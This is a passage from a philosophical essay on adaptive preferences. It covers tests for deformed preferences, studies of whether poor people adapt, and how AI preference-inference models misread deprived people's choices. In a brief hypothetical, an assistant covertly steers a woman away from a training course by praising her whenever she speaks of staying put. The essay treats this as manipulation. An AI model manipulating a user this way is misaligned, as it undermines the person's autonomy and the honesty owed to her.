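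Narayan's idea of a bundle usefully corrects Baber's picture, because the woman values some of what the veil brings and isn't simply choosing the least bad option. Outsiders are mistaken if they read her compliance as a preference for the whole bundle, or assume that she would reject all of it if she could. Narayan therefore opposes laws that force women to unveil, and compares them to a police force that chases women in make-up and scrubs their faces. She requires only a "thin" autonomy for protection against such coercion, meaning that the chooser is a normal adult without serious impairments and nobody is literally forcing her. Narayan favours education, jobs and legal rights, which help women to renegotiate the bundle themselves.

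Someone who believes in adaptive preferences can accept all this and still ask why the women value the parts they value. A woman can see the drawbacks of a practice and still be attached to the rest of it partly because of pressure. Narayan's own observations give this some support. She thinks that women are often more realistic about their choices when the oppression is blatant, as with some of the women she knew in India who gave in to arranged marriages knowing clearly what they were doing. Subtle pressure can go unrecognized. If she is right, adaptation may be most common where nobody is complaining about constraints, and interviews about the burqua would not find it.

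### What the defenders concede

The philosopher Serene Khader defends the idea of adaptive preferences but agrees with much of this. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may assume that someone who chooses the best of a bad set of options wants it all things considered, which Khader calls "psychologizing the structural". They may overlook a trade-off that circumstances impose, as when a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could endanger her income and physical safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

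The reviewer thinks Khader should go further, and asks why she still counts some rational choices under bad conditions as adaptive preferences when nothing is wrong with the preferences themselves. A thesis, *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, makes the same point with the example of a mother who marries off her daughter because she can't feed her and the girl's survival depends on a husband with a stable income. The mother's choice doesn't show that anything is wrong with her preferences. She wants her daughter to live, and would presumably prefer that she live unmarried and well fed. Observers easily miss this. In a survey for *Adaptive Preferences*, lay people often attributed adaptive attitudes to a woman who endures domestic violence.

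The defenders' main disagreement with Baber is about what counts as information. In Nussbaum's account, Vasanti had not yet learned that she had rights. Baber calls this "normative ignorance" and treats learning about other moral codes much like learning that one's family will take one back. If Baber is right, Vasanti's preferences never changed. But a person who comes to believe that she has rights has arguably acquired a new value. Under a theory that treats new values as information, almost no preferences would count as adaptive, because whatever people later came to want would count as what they had preferred all along.

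Testing what people want by offering them a better option has a similar weakness. The women near Mahabubnagar asked for clean water only after the government programme, so their requests show what they were disposed to choose by then. Baber infers that they were disposed to choose it before the programme too. That is plausible for clean water, because nearly everybody wants to avoid disease. It is less plausible for the wish to be treated as an equal citizen, which may depend on having heard of equality.

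### Do poor people adapt?

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns surveys the evidence in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter on LibreTexts, and concludes that adaptation is real but that scholars should be careful not to see it where it is absent. She cites the development researcher David Clark, who wrote in 2009 that the evidence gave "only limited support" to the adaptation argument and was hard to interpret. Later studies are larger, and most find less adaptation than Sen's examples suggest.

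The biggest of these studies, *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Andrew Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014), used yearly interviews with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. It counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median. Each year, people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The study compared each person's scores in poverty with their own scores outside it, so that naturally cheerful people could not distort the result.

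Someone just below the poverty line scored 0.138 points lower than when she was not poor, and the gap widened with the depth of poverty. For someone with half the poverty-line income it was

0.138 + 0.5 × 0.429 ≈ 0.35 points,

about as large as the fall that follows separation from a spouse. To look for adaptation, the researchers followed 8,115 first spells of poverty and asked whether the gap shrank as a spell went on. It stayed between roughly 0.2 and 0.3 points, however long the person had been poor. The only recovery came after five or more years among women, and it was partial. It came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor, and the researchers suspect a link with widowhood. They tried other poverty lines, checked whether people who escaped poverty quickly had skewed the figures, and looked at what had made people poor. None of this changed the overall finding. Satisfaction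 with income, housing and work even seemed to drift downwards as poverty lasted.

These numbers are small on a scale of 0 to 10, but their persistence matters more here. Other economists, using the same German survey, had found that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years. Clark and colleagues point out that falls into poverty are probably a small minority of those income changes, so people may get used to a pay rise without getting used to being poor.

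Dang, Lokshin and Abanokova (2019), in *Did the Poor Adapt to Their Circumstances?*, followed Russians from 2001 to 2017 and also found no adaptation to poverty, either in life satisfaction or in how wealthy people felt. Longer spells of poverty went with more dissatisfaction. In a follow-up, Dang, Abanokova and Lokshin (2020) found that people did not adapt to vulnerability (in this field, usually a high risk of becoming poor) either. The lack of adaptation was generally stronger among the better educated, but for feelings about wealth it was similar at every level of education and stronger in the countryside than in the cities. Switzerland is an exception, since life satisfaction there recovers fully among people who stay poor. Their satisfaction with their finances does not recover, which is roughly what Baber would predict if people come to accept their lives as a whole but would still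 rather have more money.

These results count against Sen's account of people who accept hardship without grumbling, but the studies leave out most of the people he was describing. Clark and colleagues had to drop anyone who was already poor at the first interview, because they couldn't tell how long that person's poverty had lasted. The remaining subjects had all been better off before, and had lost over 40 per cent of their real income on average when they became poor. A widow in Bengal in 1944, or a girl who grows up hearing that school is not for her, may never have had the standard of comparison that makes a German pensioner unhappy. Like the survey of widows, the studies also don't measure preferences, and a person can be unhappy with her life but no longer want any particular way out of it.

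Robeyns describes one study that gives more direct evidence about preferences. Tania Burchardt used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in that year, to look at sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education. Past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced whether they stayed. Participants' stated aspirations also varied with their social background. Some people turned down the better option even though it was open to them, which is the reverse of what Vasanti did.

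Baber could reply that the option was less open than it looked. A teenager from a poor family may need a wage now, or may have noticed that qualifications did little for the neighbours. Burchardt's data can't completely rule this out. But the more conditions an opportunity must meet to count as real, the harder it is to test the claim that everyone would take it. The British result seems to be the best evidence that some people do want less, though it can't show how many of those teenagers had stopped wanting an education and how many had worked out that it wouldn't help them.

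### Dorsey: does it matter whether they adapted?

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), the philosopher Dale Dorsey grants that adaptation happens but argues that it explains nothing. Whatever is wrong with an adaptive preference, he says, is also wrong with a preference for the same thing that formed some other way.

Suppose two women eat too little and are ill as a result, and neither wants more food. One grew up hungry and stopped wanting more, while the other grew up with plenty and has never cared for food. If undernourishment is bad for the first woman, it seems bad for the second too. Nussbaum's preference for philosophy over an opera career she was never going to have also adapted to what was possible, but it doesn't seem to make her worse off. In both examples, whether the preference is bad for the person depends on what she prefers, not on how she came to prefer it.

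Sen could accept this and still reject preferentism, because the woman who grew up with plenty is as good a counterexample for him as the one who grew up hungry. If Dorsey is right, the objection is about preferences for bad things, and poverty is relevant only because it produces so many of them. A poor person's preference is then not suspect just because a poor person holds it. Baber, who finds talk of deformed preferences patronising and insulting, would welcome that conclusion.

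Defenders of the idea that a preference's history matters still have two answers, depending on why preferences matter. If preferences are evidence of a person's good, their history affects how good the evidence is. If a woman would have stopped wanting an education whether or not it suited her, her not wanting one is no evidence that it doesn't suit her. If preferences matter because people have authority over their own lives, Elster's point still holds. An employer who has refused to train someone for years can't justify the refusals by citing her lack of interest, whereas an employer who never refused her can reasonably mention it. Dorsey's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that satisfied preferences make up a person's good, because on that view only the content of the preference seems to matter.

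### The cases that remain

*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes sorting these cases into beliefs, choices, desires and values instead of calling them all "preferences". Vasanti's choice to stay was based on a false belief about her family, and the mother who married off her daughter chose under pressure. People in such situations need facts, money or a safe place to go, and preferentists can recommend all of these.

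The remaining cases are adapted desires and values. A teenager who could stay in school may no longer want to because of poverty, and a woman may know that other wives live differently and still think a good wife obeys. The article considers adapted values especially difficult because a person's values are central to her sense of who she is, and changing them can cause severe distress. Khader adds that people usually lose the wish for their own good only in some parts of life, so the same woman may accept an unequal share of food at home and fight hard for her daughter's schooling.

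Some cases are hard to classify as either wanting less or settling for less. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) argues that when deceit has become a way of life for a woman, the line between rational choice and rationalisation blurs. A woman who starts out acting contented to keep the peace may be unable to say, twenty years later, whether she is still acting. Baber's distinction between preferring a life and putting up with it assumes that there is a fact about which she is doing, which may not be true in her case.

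The version of Rosa with the vindictive employer fits Baber's analysis exactly. She would most like to take the course without being punished. Failing that, she would rather skip it without reminders than skip it and keep getting them. An assistant that stops reminding her gives her her second choice instead of her third. By preferentism's own standard, it would do better if it also looked for a course her employer couldn't punish her for, provided she was happy for it to look.

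The Rosa who gave up after years of refusals is harder to classify. Baber would want to know how she would respond to a real offer, such as a free place during working hours with a promotion at the end. If she took it, she had preferred the course all along and had stopped asking because she expected to be refused. If she believed the offer and still said no, she no longer wants the course. But the Rosa who thought it over and found that the course wasn't for her would also say no. The offer can therefore identify a constrained choice, but it can't distinguish an adaptive preference from an ordinary lack of interest. To do that, we would need to know how Rosa would have felt if nobody had refused her. Rosa may not know that herself, and an assistant that sees only her messages is even less likely to.

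Dorsey would say that the assistant needn't find out, because the two women prefer the same thing, and if silence is good for one it is good for the other. That seems right if the only issue is whether silence satisfies them. It is less convincing if the assistant uses a woman's refusal to judge whether the course would do her any good, since only one of the two has really considered that.

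## What makes a preference deformed?

Dorsey thinks that if an adapted preference is bad for someone, the problem is what she prefers. Philosophers who think a preference's history matters have to say which histories make a preference suspect, since every preference has one. Rosa did not choose the childhood that gave her a taste for salty food, but nobody thinks that taste is suspect.

Several philosophers have proposed tests for deformed preferences. Ben Colburn looks for influences that stay hidden from the person, and David Enoch looks for injustice. Serene Khader and Anita Superson pay more attention to what the person wants. Two more examples, besides the four versions of Rosa, will help compare these tests. Daniel lost the use of his legs in an accident at twenty. He is now thirty-five, uses a wheelchair, likes his life and says he would turn down a cure. Helen joined a strict religious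 community at thirty. She gave up her job for it, and she accepts its elders' rulings on what she may read and whom she may see.

### Why endorsement is not enough

A natural suggestion is that a preference is a person's own if she approves of having it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have higher-order preferences, or preferences about their preferences. For example, an addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Gerald Dworkin built a theory of autonomy on this idea, defining autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's ordinary preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

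Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, recounts Marilyn Friedman's counterexample to Dworkin's theory of autonomy. A woman raised to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wants to be free of such disobedient wishes. Dworkin's theory favours the second desire because it is higher-order. Friedman thinks the woman would be more autonomous if she left the dishes.

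Enoch describes a woman who feels no such conflict. She lives in a highly conservative society where wives often go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need, and she wholeheartedly prefers this arrangement. If a lack of inner conflict were enough to make people's preferences their own, the most thoroughly oppressed people would count as fully autonomous.

### Influences that must stay hidden

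Colburn holds that autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself that something is valuable when she would judge it so on reflection and nothing interferes with that reflection in a way that makes the decision no longer hers. He counts covert influence as one kind of interference. An influence is covert if it explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know that it does.

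He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream, and would say they want it because it is delicious. If the manager told them about the adverts, some would find another reason to want it, and others would see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the adverts alone would no longer explain a preference they sincerely held.

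It matters whether an influence has to stay hidden to work or just happens to go unnoticed. Elster objected to preferences that form behind a person's back, and Colburn thinks that if this only meant "unconsciously", it would condemn most of what people want. Hunger makes people want food without any conscious decision, but learning this doesn't stop them wanting it. A gifted pianist may go into cancer research without ever weighing the two careers, yet could explain the choice if asked.

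The fox fails Colburn's test. If he realised that he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't reach them, he could not go on disliking them for their sourness. A person who deliberately trains herself out of an ambition passes, because she knows why she lost it.

The Rosa who thought the course over passes, and so does the Rosa with the vindictive employer, who knows why she is silent. Whether the Rosa who gave up passes depends on whether she knows why she lost interest. If she tells everyone that the course is a waste of time, and her only real reason for thinking so is that the hotel kept refusing her, the influence is covert and she fails. But if she says, "They turned me down so often that I lost interest," she passes, because she knows the reason and knowing it doesn't make it any less the reason. This is awkward, because the refusals had the same effect in both cases and the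 second Rosa only understands it better.

In the case where an assistant talked Rosa out of the course, whether her preference is deformed depends on how the assistant did it. If it showed her good evidence that the course rarely led to jobs, she could know how it had influenced her and still be persuaded. If it praised her whenever she spoke of staying put, and she took the praise for an honest opinion, the influence was covert.

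Daniel passes easily because he knows he would never have come to value this life without the accident. Helen passes if she joined for the reasons she gives. Colburn contrasts such a person with a victim of brainwashing, whose rapturous account of seeing the light plays no part in the true explanation. He adds in a note that someone who has failed to change his own character might ask an expert in covert persuasion to do it. That person knows he decided to be changed, even though the means are hidden from him. Helen may likewise have joined because she wanted the community to remake her.

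Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself, so a preference can pass his test and still have something wrong with it. Begon adopts the test in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* and shows that it misses some preferences formed by sexism. One woman gives up her dream of being a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She rejects his view that women aren't cut out for science, so that view could not explain her preference once she saw its effect, and her preference fails the test. Another woman has absorbed a complete set of sexist beliefs. She thinks women belong at home, and would give that as her reason for not wanting a job. Her preference passes because the influence on it isn't covert.

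Begon accepts this result. Given the second woman's present outlook, Begon sees no reason to doubt her authority on her own well-being, but denies that her acquiescence shows what society owes her. On this account, a preference can be a good guide to a person's interests as things stand and a bad guide to her entitlements, or the reverse. For example, a deaf person might have come to prefer a life without music through influences that he would reject if he saw them. His preference would then be a poor guide to his well-being, but if he has other kinds of aesthetic experience, Begon sees no injustice for the state to correct.

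### Injustice in the history

Enoch thinks the preference of the woman who goes hungry is not fully autonomous, even if she could explain it perfectly. On his account, a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions, meaning conditions that violate the person's own rights, shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox's preference in the fable doesn't meet this condition, because nobody wronged him. If he had been entitled to the grapes and someone had moved them out of reach, his change of heart would not have been fully autonomous.

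Enoch treats whether adaptive preferences are irrational as a separate question, and thinks they often are in one respect. If Rosa stops wanting the course because wanting it hurts, she has a reason to be rid of the desire, but no reason to think less of the course. He compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because somebody offered you money to believe it. Giving up the desire may still be sensible, and he doesn't think the irrationality makes the preference any less hers.

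The phrase "in the appropriate way" is meant to exclude cases like this one. Kidnappers hold a man for years in a room with a piano, and he develops a love of playing that lasts after his release. An injustice caused this love, but the love still seems to be his own. According to Enoch, this is because the injustice of the confinement had nothing to do with the music. He concedes that he can't say exactly which causal chains are appropriate, and relies on people to recognise a deviant one when they see it.

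He also holds that a preference is less autonomous the graver the injustice that helped cause it, and the larger the part that injustice played. But he allows that people can later make such a preference their own, perhaps by understanding the injustice behind it and still endorsing the preference.

On this test, it matters why the hotel refused Rosa. If it passed her over because of her sex or accent, her loss of interest is not fully autonomous. If the hotel had few places and drew lots, her loss of interest may be autonomous, even though her disappointment and state of mind are the same. Daniel's liking for his life may pass, since his accident may have been nobody's fault. Even if an employer's negligence caused the accident, his liking might resemble the prisoner's love of the piano, since he came to like his life by living it. Helen passes unless she joined because somebody wronged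 her, for example if the community was her only refuge from a family that mistreated her. In the case where the assistant worked on Rosa, Enoch agrees that manipulation may undermine autonomy, but doubts that anyone can define manipulation without moral terms.

Even where Enoch's test finds a fault in a preference, a preferentist may not have to care. Enoch compares a simple desire to an itch, which gives a person a reason to scratch regardless of its cause. If preferences are like that, satisfying one that injustice produced benefits a person as much as satisfying any other. A theorist could instead treat preferences as responses to reasons, so that their history matters. But Enoch suspects that anyone who builds objective standards into preferences might as well adopt an objective theory of well-being. He thinks that because injustice shaped the hungry woman's choices, they lack a different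 value, that of making her the author of her own life. This is a loss only if something besides satisfied preferences matters.

### Pettigrew's challenge

*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes people who seem autonomous although oppression shaped what they want. In one example, a gay man in a severely homophobic society values self-sufficiency and would rather fix his problems alone. He can't stop police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time the collective work becomes a large part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it over ending the homophobia single-handed. His preference adapted to the options that oppression left him, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous.

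Another example is a society that thinks men are naturally wise, so it corrects selfishness and cruelty in girls but never in boys. The men grow up with bad values and the women with good ones. The arrangement is unjust to women, yet Pettigrew is reluctant to say that their good values are not their own.

Enoch can reply that the activist has made his preference his own, because he endorses it while fully aware of the oppression behind it. That reply seems right about the activist, but it doesn't obviously cover the women, who may never have thought about how their upbringing differed from their brothers'.

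Pettigrew also worries that Enoch's test is circular. Imagine a society that offers women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest, and that raises both to want, in moderation, what they will get. Whether this society is unjust depends partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, setting aside any that are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's test, whether they are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is unjust. This problem arises only for those who judge justice at least partly by whether preferences are satisfied. Anyone who holds that underfeeding a woman violates her rights, whatever she wants, can apply the test to her without circularity. A thoroughgoing preferentist can't do this, which is a reason to doubt that preferentists could use the test to repair their theory.

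In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew argues that whether unjust pressure weakens consent depends on how the pressure changed what the person wants. Suppose you give a visitor an ornament because you always put other people first, and you became like that because your family punished you whenever you wanted anything for yourself. Having the preferences your family demanded kept you safe, since you would never slip up. Or suppose you agree to risky surgery because every film, lesson and conversation in your society taught you that only a productive life is worth living. Pettigrew thinks your consent is weakened in both cases, though it still counts for something.

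Holt, by contrast, never wanted children, and has one only to escape social penalties and pressure from a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work. Games that once looked dull and repetitive now seem a way to form a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, because Holt's preference came from paying close attention to the work itself. The pressure forced Holt into parenthood, but left Holt free to make up their own mind about it. Punishment leaves a person little room to make up her own mind, and a society that hides the alternatives withholds information she needs to judge well.

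This improves on asking only whether there was an injustice. If the hotel unjustly kept Rosa in her job, and over the years she came to enjoy the work and the people, her wish to stay may be as sound as Holt's. If she stopped wanting the course because colleagues mocked her each time she applied, her wish to stay is not as sound. But "room for agency" is vaguer than Enoch's criterion, and Pettigrew does not say how much room is enough.

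### What the preference is for

A different approach is to ask whether the thing a person wants is bad for her. The earlier review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out Khader's definition of an adaptive preference, which has three conditions. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that don't favour basic flourishing, and we believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions. The preference need not be irrational or unconscious, and she need not have talked herself out of something better. Begon reports that Khader avoids using autonomy in the definition partly because tests of autonomy rest on the unsupported assumption that people with adaptive preferences reflect less than everyone else.

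The woman who goes hungry for her husband's sake meets the first two conditions, and probably the third. The Rosa who gave up may not meet the first, because a hotel cleaner can have health, friends and self-respect without further training. She would meet it if the job left her too poor to eat properly. So Khader's test doesn't treat the case that troubles the other theorists most as deformed, which will seem right to people who care about hunger but not about thwarted careers. Helen's obedience may well conflict with flourishing if flourishing includes thinking for oneself, as it does on Nussbaum's list. But Helen chose it as an adult with a job and other options, so she fails the second condition. A woman born into the same community, with no schooling outside it, might meet all three.

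For Superson, a woman's desire is deformed if patriarchy has led her to want something that helps sustain it, such as being subservient to men. This shifts attention from the woman's flourishing to the effects of her desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* lists among the field's questions whether satisfying such desires contributes to women's own oppression. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), Superson argues that a fully informed woman of sound mind can still have deformed desires. She therefore adds a condition, inspired by Kant, that it is irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth to adopt them.

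If the hotel relies on women who don't ask for promotion, Rosa's desire to refuse the course serves that arrangement whether she gave up or thought the course over and wasn't interested. Superson can tell the two cases apart only by looking at how Rosa came to want what she does. If Helen's community puts men in charge, Superson would presumably question her wish to obey but not the same wish in a male convert.

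Enoch doubts that a preference's content can make it less autonomous. If somebody used unjust means to turn a person's bad preference into a good one, the new preference's content would be fine, but it would not be her own. He also thinks that for any preference, however strange, there are circumstances in which someone could hold it autonomously. For example, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expects her to. Pettigrew makes the same point with Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", the imaginary woman who takes the leg if there is chicken and sits in the draught if there is one. Such selflessness might look odd but almost admirable in a man who had reflected on his values in a fairly equal society.

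These objections count against tests that use content alone. Khader's second condition requires bad surroundings, so the woman who goes hungry for love would not meet it if she lived in a decent society. Content also explains a difference that a test based on history misses. Begon notes that people may distrust a woman's unconsidered preference to undergo genital cutting, but not another woman's equally unconsidered preference to avoid it.

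### The charge against Daniel

Tests that rely on a preference's content need a view about which lives are bad, and people's views about disability are often mistaken. Begon cites growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than others do, and sometimes higher. Non-disabled people find this so surprising that it is called the "disability paradox". One way to explain it away is to say that disabled people have adapted.

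The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects that explanation in her 2016 book *The Minority Body*. She argues that a physical disability does not in itself make a life better or worse, although it can harm particular people, and some of its harms would remain even in a much more inclusive society. Much of her evidence is disabled people's testimony about their own lives, so she has to show that it is reliable. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out three replies.

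Barnes's first reply is that if a limited range of options discredits Daniel's contentment, it should also discredit the contentment of men, who can't become pregnant or give birth. A defender of Sen and Nussbaum will answer that an adaptive preference must also be for something worse, and that being male is not worse. Barnes's second reply is that the two sides dispute whether disability is worse, so nobody can assume that it is in order to dismiss the people who deny it. Her third reply is that such dismissal is a "testimonial injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for believing people less because they belong to a stigmatised group. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes limits her claim to most such testimony, which leaves room for individual cases of adaptation.

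The reviewers agree with the second reply, but worry that if nobody may assume that Daniel's preference is adaptive, perhaps nobody may assume that it isn't, and then his testimony can't support Barnes's view either. I think the two assumptions are less alike than this suggests. People ordinarily accept what others report about their own lives unless they have a particular reason for doubt, and a neutral party could not accept "he is disabled" as such a reason. Daniel's testimony therefore has some weight, though it doesn't settle how good his life is.

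The objection applies to some tests more than others. Colburn's gives no general reason to doubt Daniel, and Enoch's gives one only if an injustice shaped his preference. Khader's depends on whether life in a wheelchair conflicts with basic flourishing, which is the original dispute. Her third condition may help, depending on what counts as better conditions. If they are ramps and decent treatment, they would probably make Daniel more content with his life, so his preference would not count as adaptive. If they include being able to walk, the test assumes the answer to the dispute. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that both autonomy-based and well-being-based accounts of adaptive preference would reject blanket claims that disabled people's judgements of their own lives are distorted.

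Barnes proposes that a preference is suspect if it clearly conflicts with the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. This test works for a battered wife who says she wants to stay. Begon objects that women who have absorbed milder forms of sexism may feel no such conflict, and that situations people are right to prefer, such as a demanding job, can also frighten them.

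### Bad for her then, good for her now

The tests so far give each preference a single verdict. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in her life and good for her from another. Her argument relies on experiences that deeply change what a person cares about, and with it the standards by which she judges her own life. Before such an experience, a person might be better off having a different one that would not leave her with the adaptive preference. Afterwards, what she has come to prefer may now be better for her than the alternative.

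Suppose the Rosa who gave up is now fifty, and wanted the course at twenty-five. Her friends work at the hotel, she arranges her week around her grandchildren, and the job the course leads to would mean moving away. The refusals can have harmed her at twenty-five even if the course would do her little good now. Begon makes the compatible point that abandoning a plan people have followed for many years may not improve their lives, even if they began it for reasons they would never have endorsed.

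Terlazzo's argument makes it somewhat less important to decide whether history or content makes a preference deformed. A preference's history can show that somebody wronged Rosa, or that her life might have gone better, without showing that satisfying the preference today would be bad for her. An adviser who wants to help Rosa at fifty has to start from what she cares about now, while somebody designing the hotel's training scheme should think about the women who are twenty-five.

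### What an observer would have to know

The tests need different information, and outsiders can't get all of it.

| Test | About the past | About what she wants | About what would happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colburn | What produced the preference | Nothing | Whether that would still explain it if she knew |
| Enoch | Whether an injustice to her shaped it, and how | Nothing | Whether she has made it, or would make it, her own |
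| Khader | Whether conditions were bad when she formed it | Whether it conflicts with basic flourishing | Whether she might change it after scrutiny and in better conditions |
| Superson | Whether oppression produced it | Whether it serves the oppressive system | Whether she would adopt it if she appreciated her equal worth |

An observer can judge a preference's content most easily, because people reveal it whenever they say what they want. An outsider may therefore apply Khader's or Superson's test from content alone and misjudge Daniel. Enoch's test depends on facts about the world that sometimes appear in public records, such as whether the hotel promoted men and passed over women. An outsider may know these facts better than Rosa does. But the records can't show whether discrimination caused her to lose interest, and Enoch thinks the obstacles to finding out which description fits a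 particular woman are almost insurmountable. He adds that the inquiry may be morally unacceptable, since it would mean prying into her marriage or her faith.

Sometimes asking people directly is enough to find out what they would want under better conditions. Begon describes a disabled person who doesn't apply to university because universities exclude and mistreat people like them. This is a constrained choice, so they might well say yes if asked whether they would go to a properly accessible university. The question wouldn't work with someone who thinks that university is not for people like them.

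Colburn's test also suggests that an observer could tell Rosa what seems to lie behind her refusal and see whether she still refuses. One difficulty, which Begon mentions, is that a person may learn in therapy that stigma produced one of her preferences, push the thought to the back of her mind, and go on insisting that she never wanted to go to university anyway. Another is that Rosa may change her mind only because she trusts the observer, not because she has recognised the truth. The observer would then be one more influence on what she wants.

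## What does an AI learn from people who have adapted to deprivation?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) brought Sen's point about deprived people into the debate on AI. He raises several objections to AI systems that infer what people prefer from what they do. People sometimes choose what harms them, and some preferences are malicious or are about how others should live. Preferences also adapt to people's circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen, who wrote that a person who has had a life of misfortune may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up in better circumstances. She may want less because she wrongly believes she is entitled to no more. An AI that responds to her preferences could then be acting on data that are "heavily compromised" and reflect entrenched discrimination.

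Gabriel doesn't explain how the data become compromised, but it could happen in two ways. The AI may wrongly infer that a deprived woman doesn't want more, or it may infer this correctly because she has stopped wanting more.

### Running the choice model on Rosa

The Boltzmann formula, P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]), can put numbers on both cases. Set β, the measure of how reliably a person chooses, to 1, and suppose the Rosa who thought the course over values staying as she is at 6 and taking the course at 3. She declines with probability

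e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³) ≈ 0.95

The Rosa with the vindictive employer values the course at 10 and staying at 4, but she expects a penalty for enrolling that would cost her 8. Enrolling is therefore worth only 2 to her, and she declines with probability

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) ≈ 0.88

If each woman received twenty invitations, one would turn down about nineteen and the other about eighteen. An AI that saw only those answers could hardly tell the women apart, though one of them badly wants the course.

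The AI infers what the woman with the vindictive employer wants by working backwards from her refusal rate. A rate of 0.88 means that declining is worth 2 points more to her than enrolling. If the AI's model leaves out the employer, it will conclude that she would rather clean rooms than train. If the model includes the 8-point penalty, the AI adds those points back and correctly finds that the course itself is worth 6 points more to her than staying. A rough estimate is enough, since any penalty above 2 points gives the right answer about which she prefers. But an AI that expects her employer only to complain, and puts the penalty at 1, will still conclude that she prefers cleaning rooms.

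A similar error occurs when the AI is mistaken about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot wrongly assumes that the shopper could also see a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts, so it is liable to conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot learns nearly the opposite of what the person wants. Some mistakes about options do much less damage than others, so designers may be able to choose which way to err. For Rosa, the dangerous mistake is to assume that a place was always open to her, because if the hotel refused her every year, the AI will count each year as a choice to go on cleaning.

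### The woman who gave up

Suppose the Rosa who gave up once felt the same way as the woman with the vindictive employer, but years of refusals have changed Rosa's values.

| Version of Rosa | Staying | Course | Penalty | Chance of declining | Course minus staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it over | 6 | 3 | None | 0.95 | −3 |
| Vindictive employer | 4 | 10 | 8 | 0.88 | +6 |
| Gave up | 6 (once 4) | 3 (once 10) | None | 0.95 | −3 |

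The last column is what an AI would infer if it knew about every penalty. It recovers the wish of the woman with the vindictive employer, but it gives the same result for the other two women because their present preferences are the same. The model has a number for what each option is worth to a person now and nothing for how it came to be worth that. A thousand more refusals would only fix the gap of 3 points more precisely. (The Rosa whom an assistant talked out of the course could look the same too.)

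Older records would help a little, because Rosa's applications from twenty years ago would show the AI that she used to want the course. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning an AI to a snapshot of changing preferences risks misrepresenting people's longer-term commitments, and a history would reduce that risk. But a woman who took the first class and found it dull would leave a similar record of strong interest followed by none. Elster would call her change of mind learning. Someone would still have to find out why Rosa lost interest.

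Rosa's refusals are sound evidence of what she prefers. They are "compromised" only when the AI uses them to judge something else, such as whether the course would be good for her or what the hotel owes her. Gabriel's complaint is that preferences are unreliable evidence of what people "really want or deserve". A preferentist could accept the part about deserving and still hold that Rosa's good lies in what she now prefers.

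Developers who want an AI to look behind present preferences would have to add an assumption that people's choices can't confirm. They already make some assumptions of this kind. Gabriel cites a result by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that many different reward functions fit any observed behaviour equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a stronger result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that behaviour can't rule out the possibility that people are trying to get what they like least. In the formula, if Rosa's β is −1 and she values staying at −6 and the course at −3, she also declines with probability 0.95. Favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out this one either. We reject it because of what we already think about people.

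It is uncontroversial that people usually try to get what they want, but an AI that assumes a hotel cleaner would want the course if nobody had refused her is making a claim about one woman's life, and it may be false. If the AI assumed the same about the Rosa who thought it over, it would push a course on someone who has good reasons to decline.

Few alignment researchers have included any assumption of this sort. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, each citing at least one of four influential papers in the field. They found that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values and 53 per cent treated values as static. The second figure is less reliable, because their annotators agreed on that question only about half the time, compared with 86 per cent for the question about preferences.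 Still, a method that treats a person's values as static cannot represent adaptation.

### Sharing out twelve hours

When an AI only decides whether to send Rosa a reminder, a mistake does her little harm. A mistake can harm her more when the AI shares out something scarce according to how much people want it.

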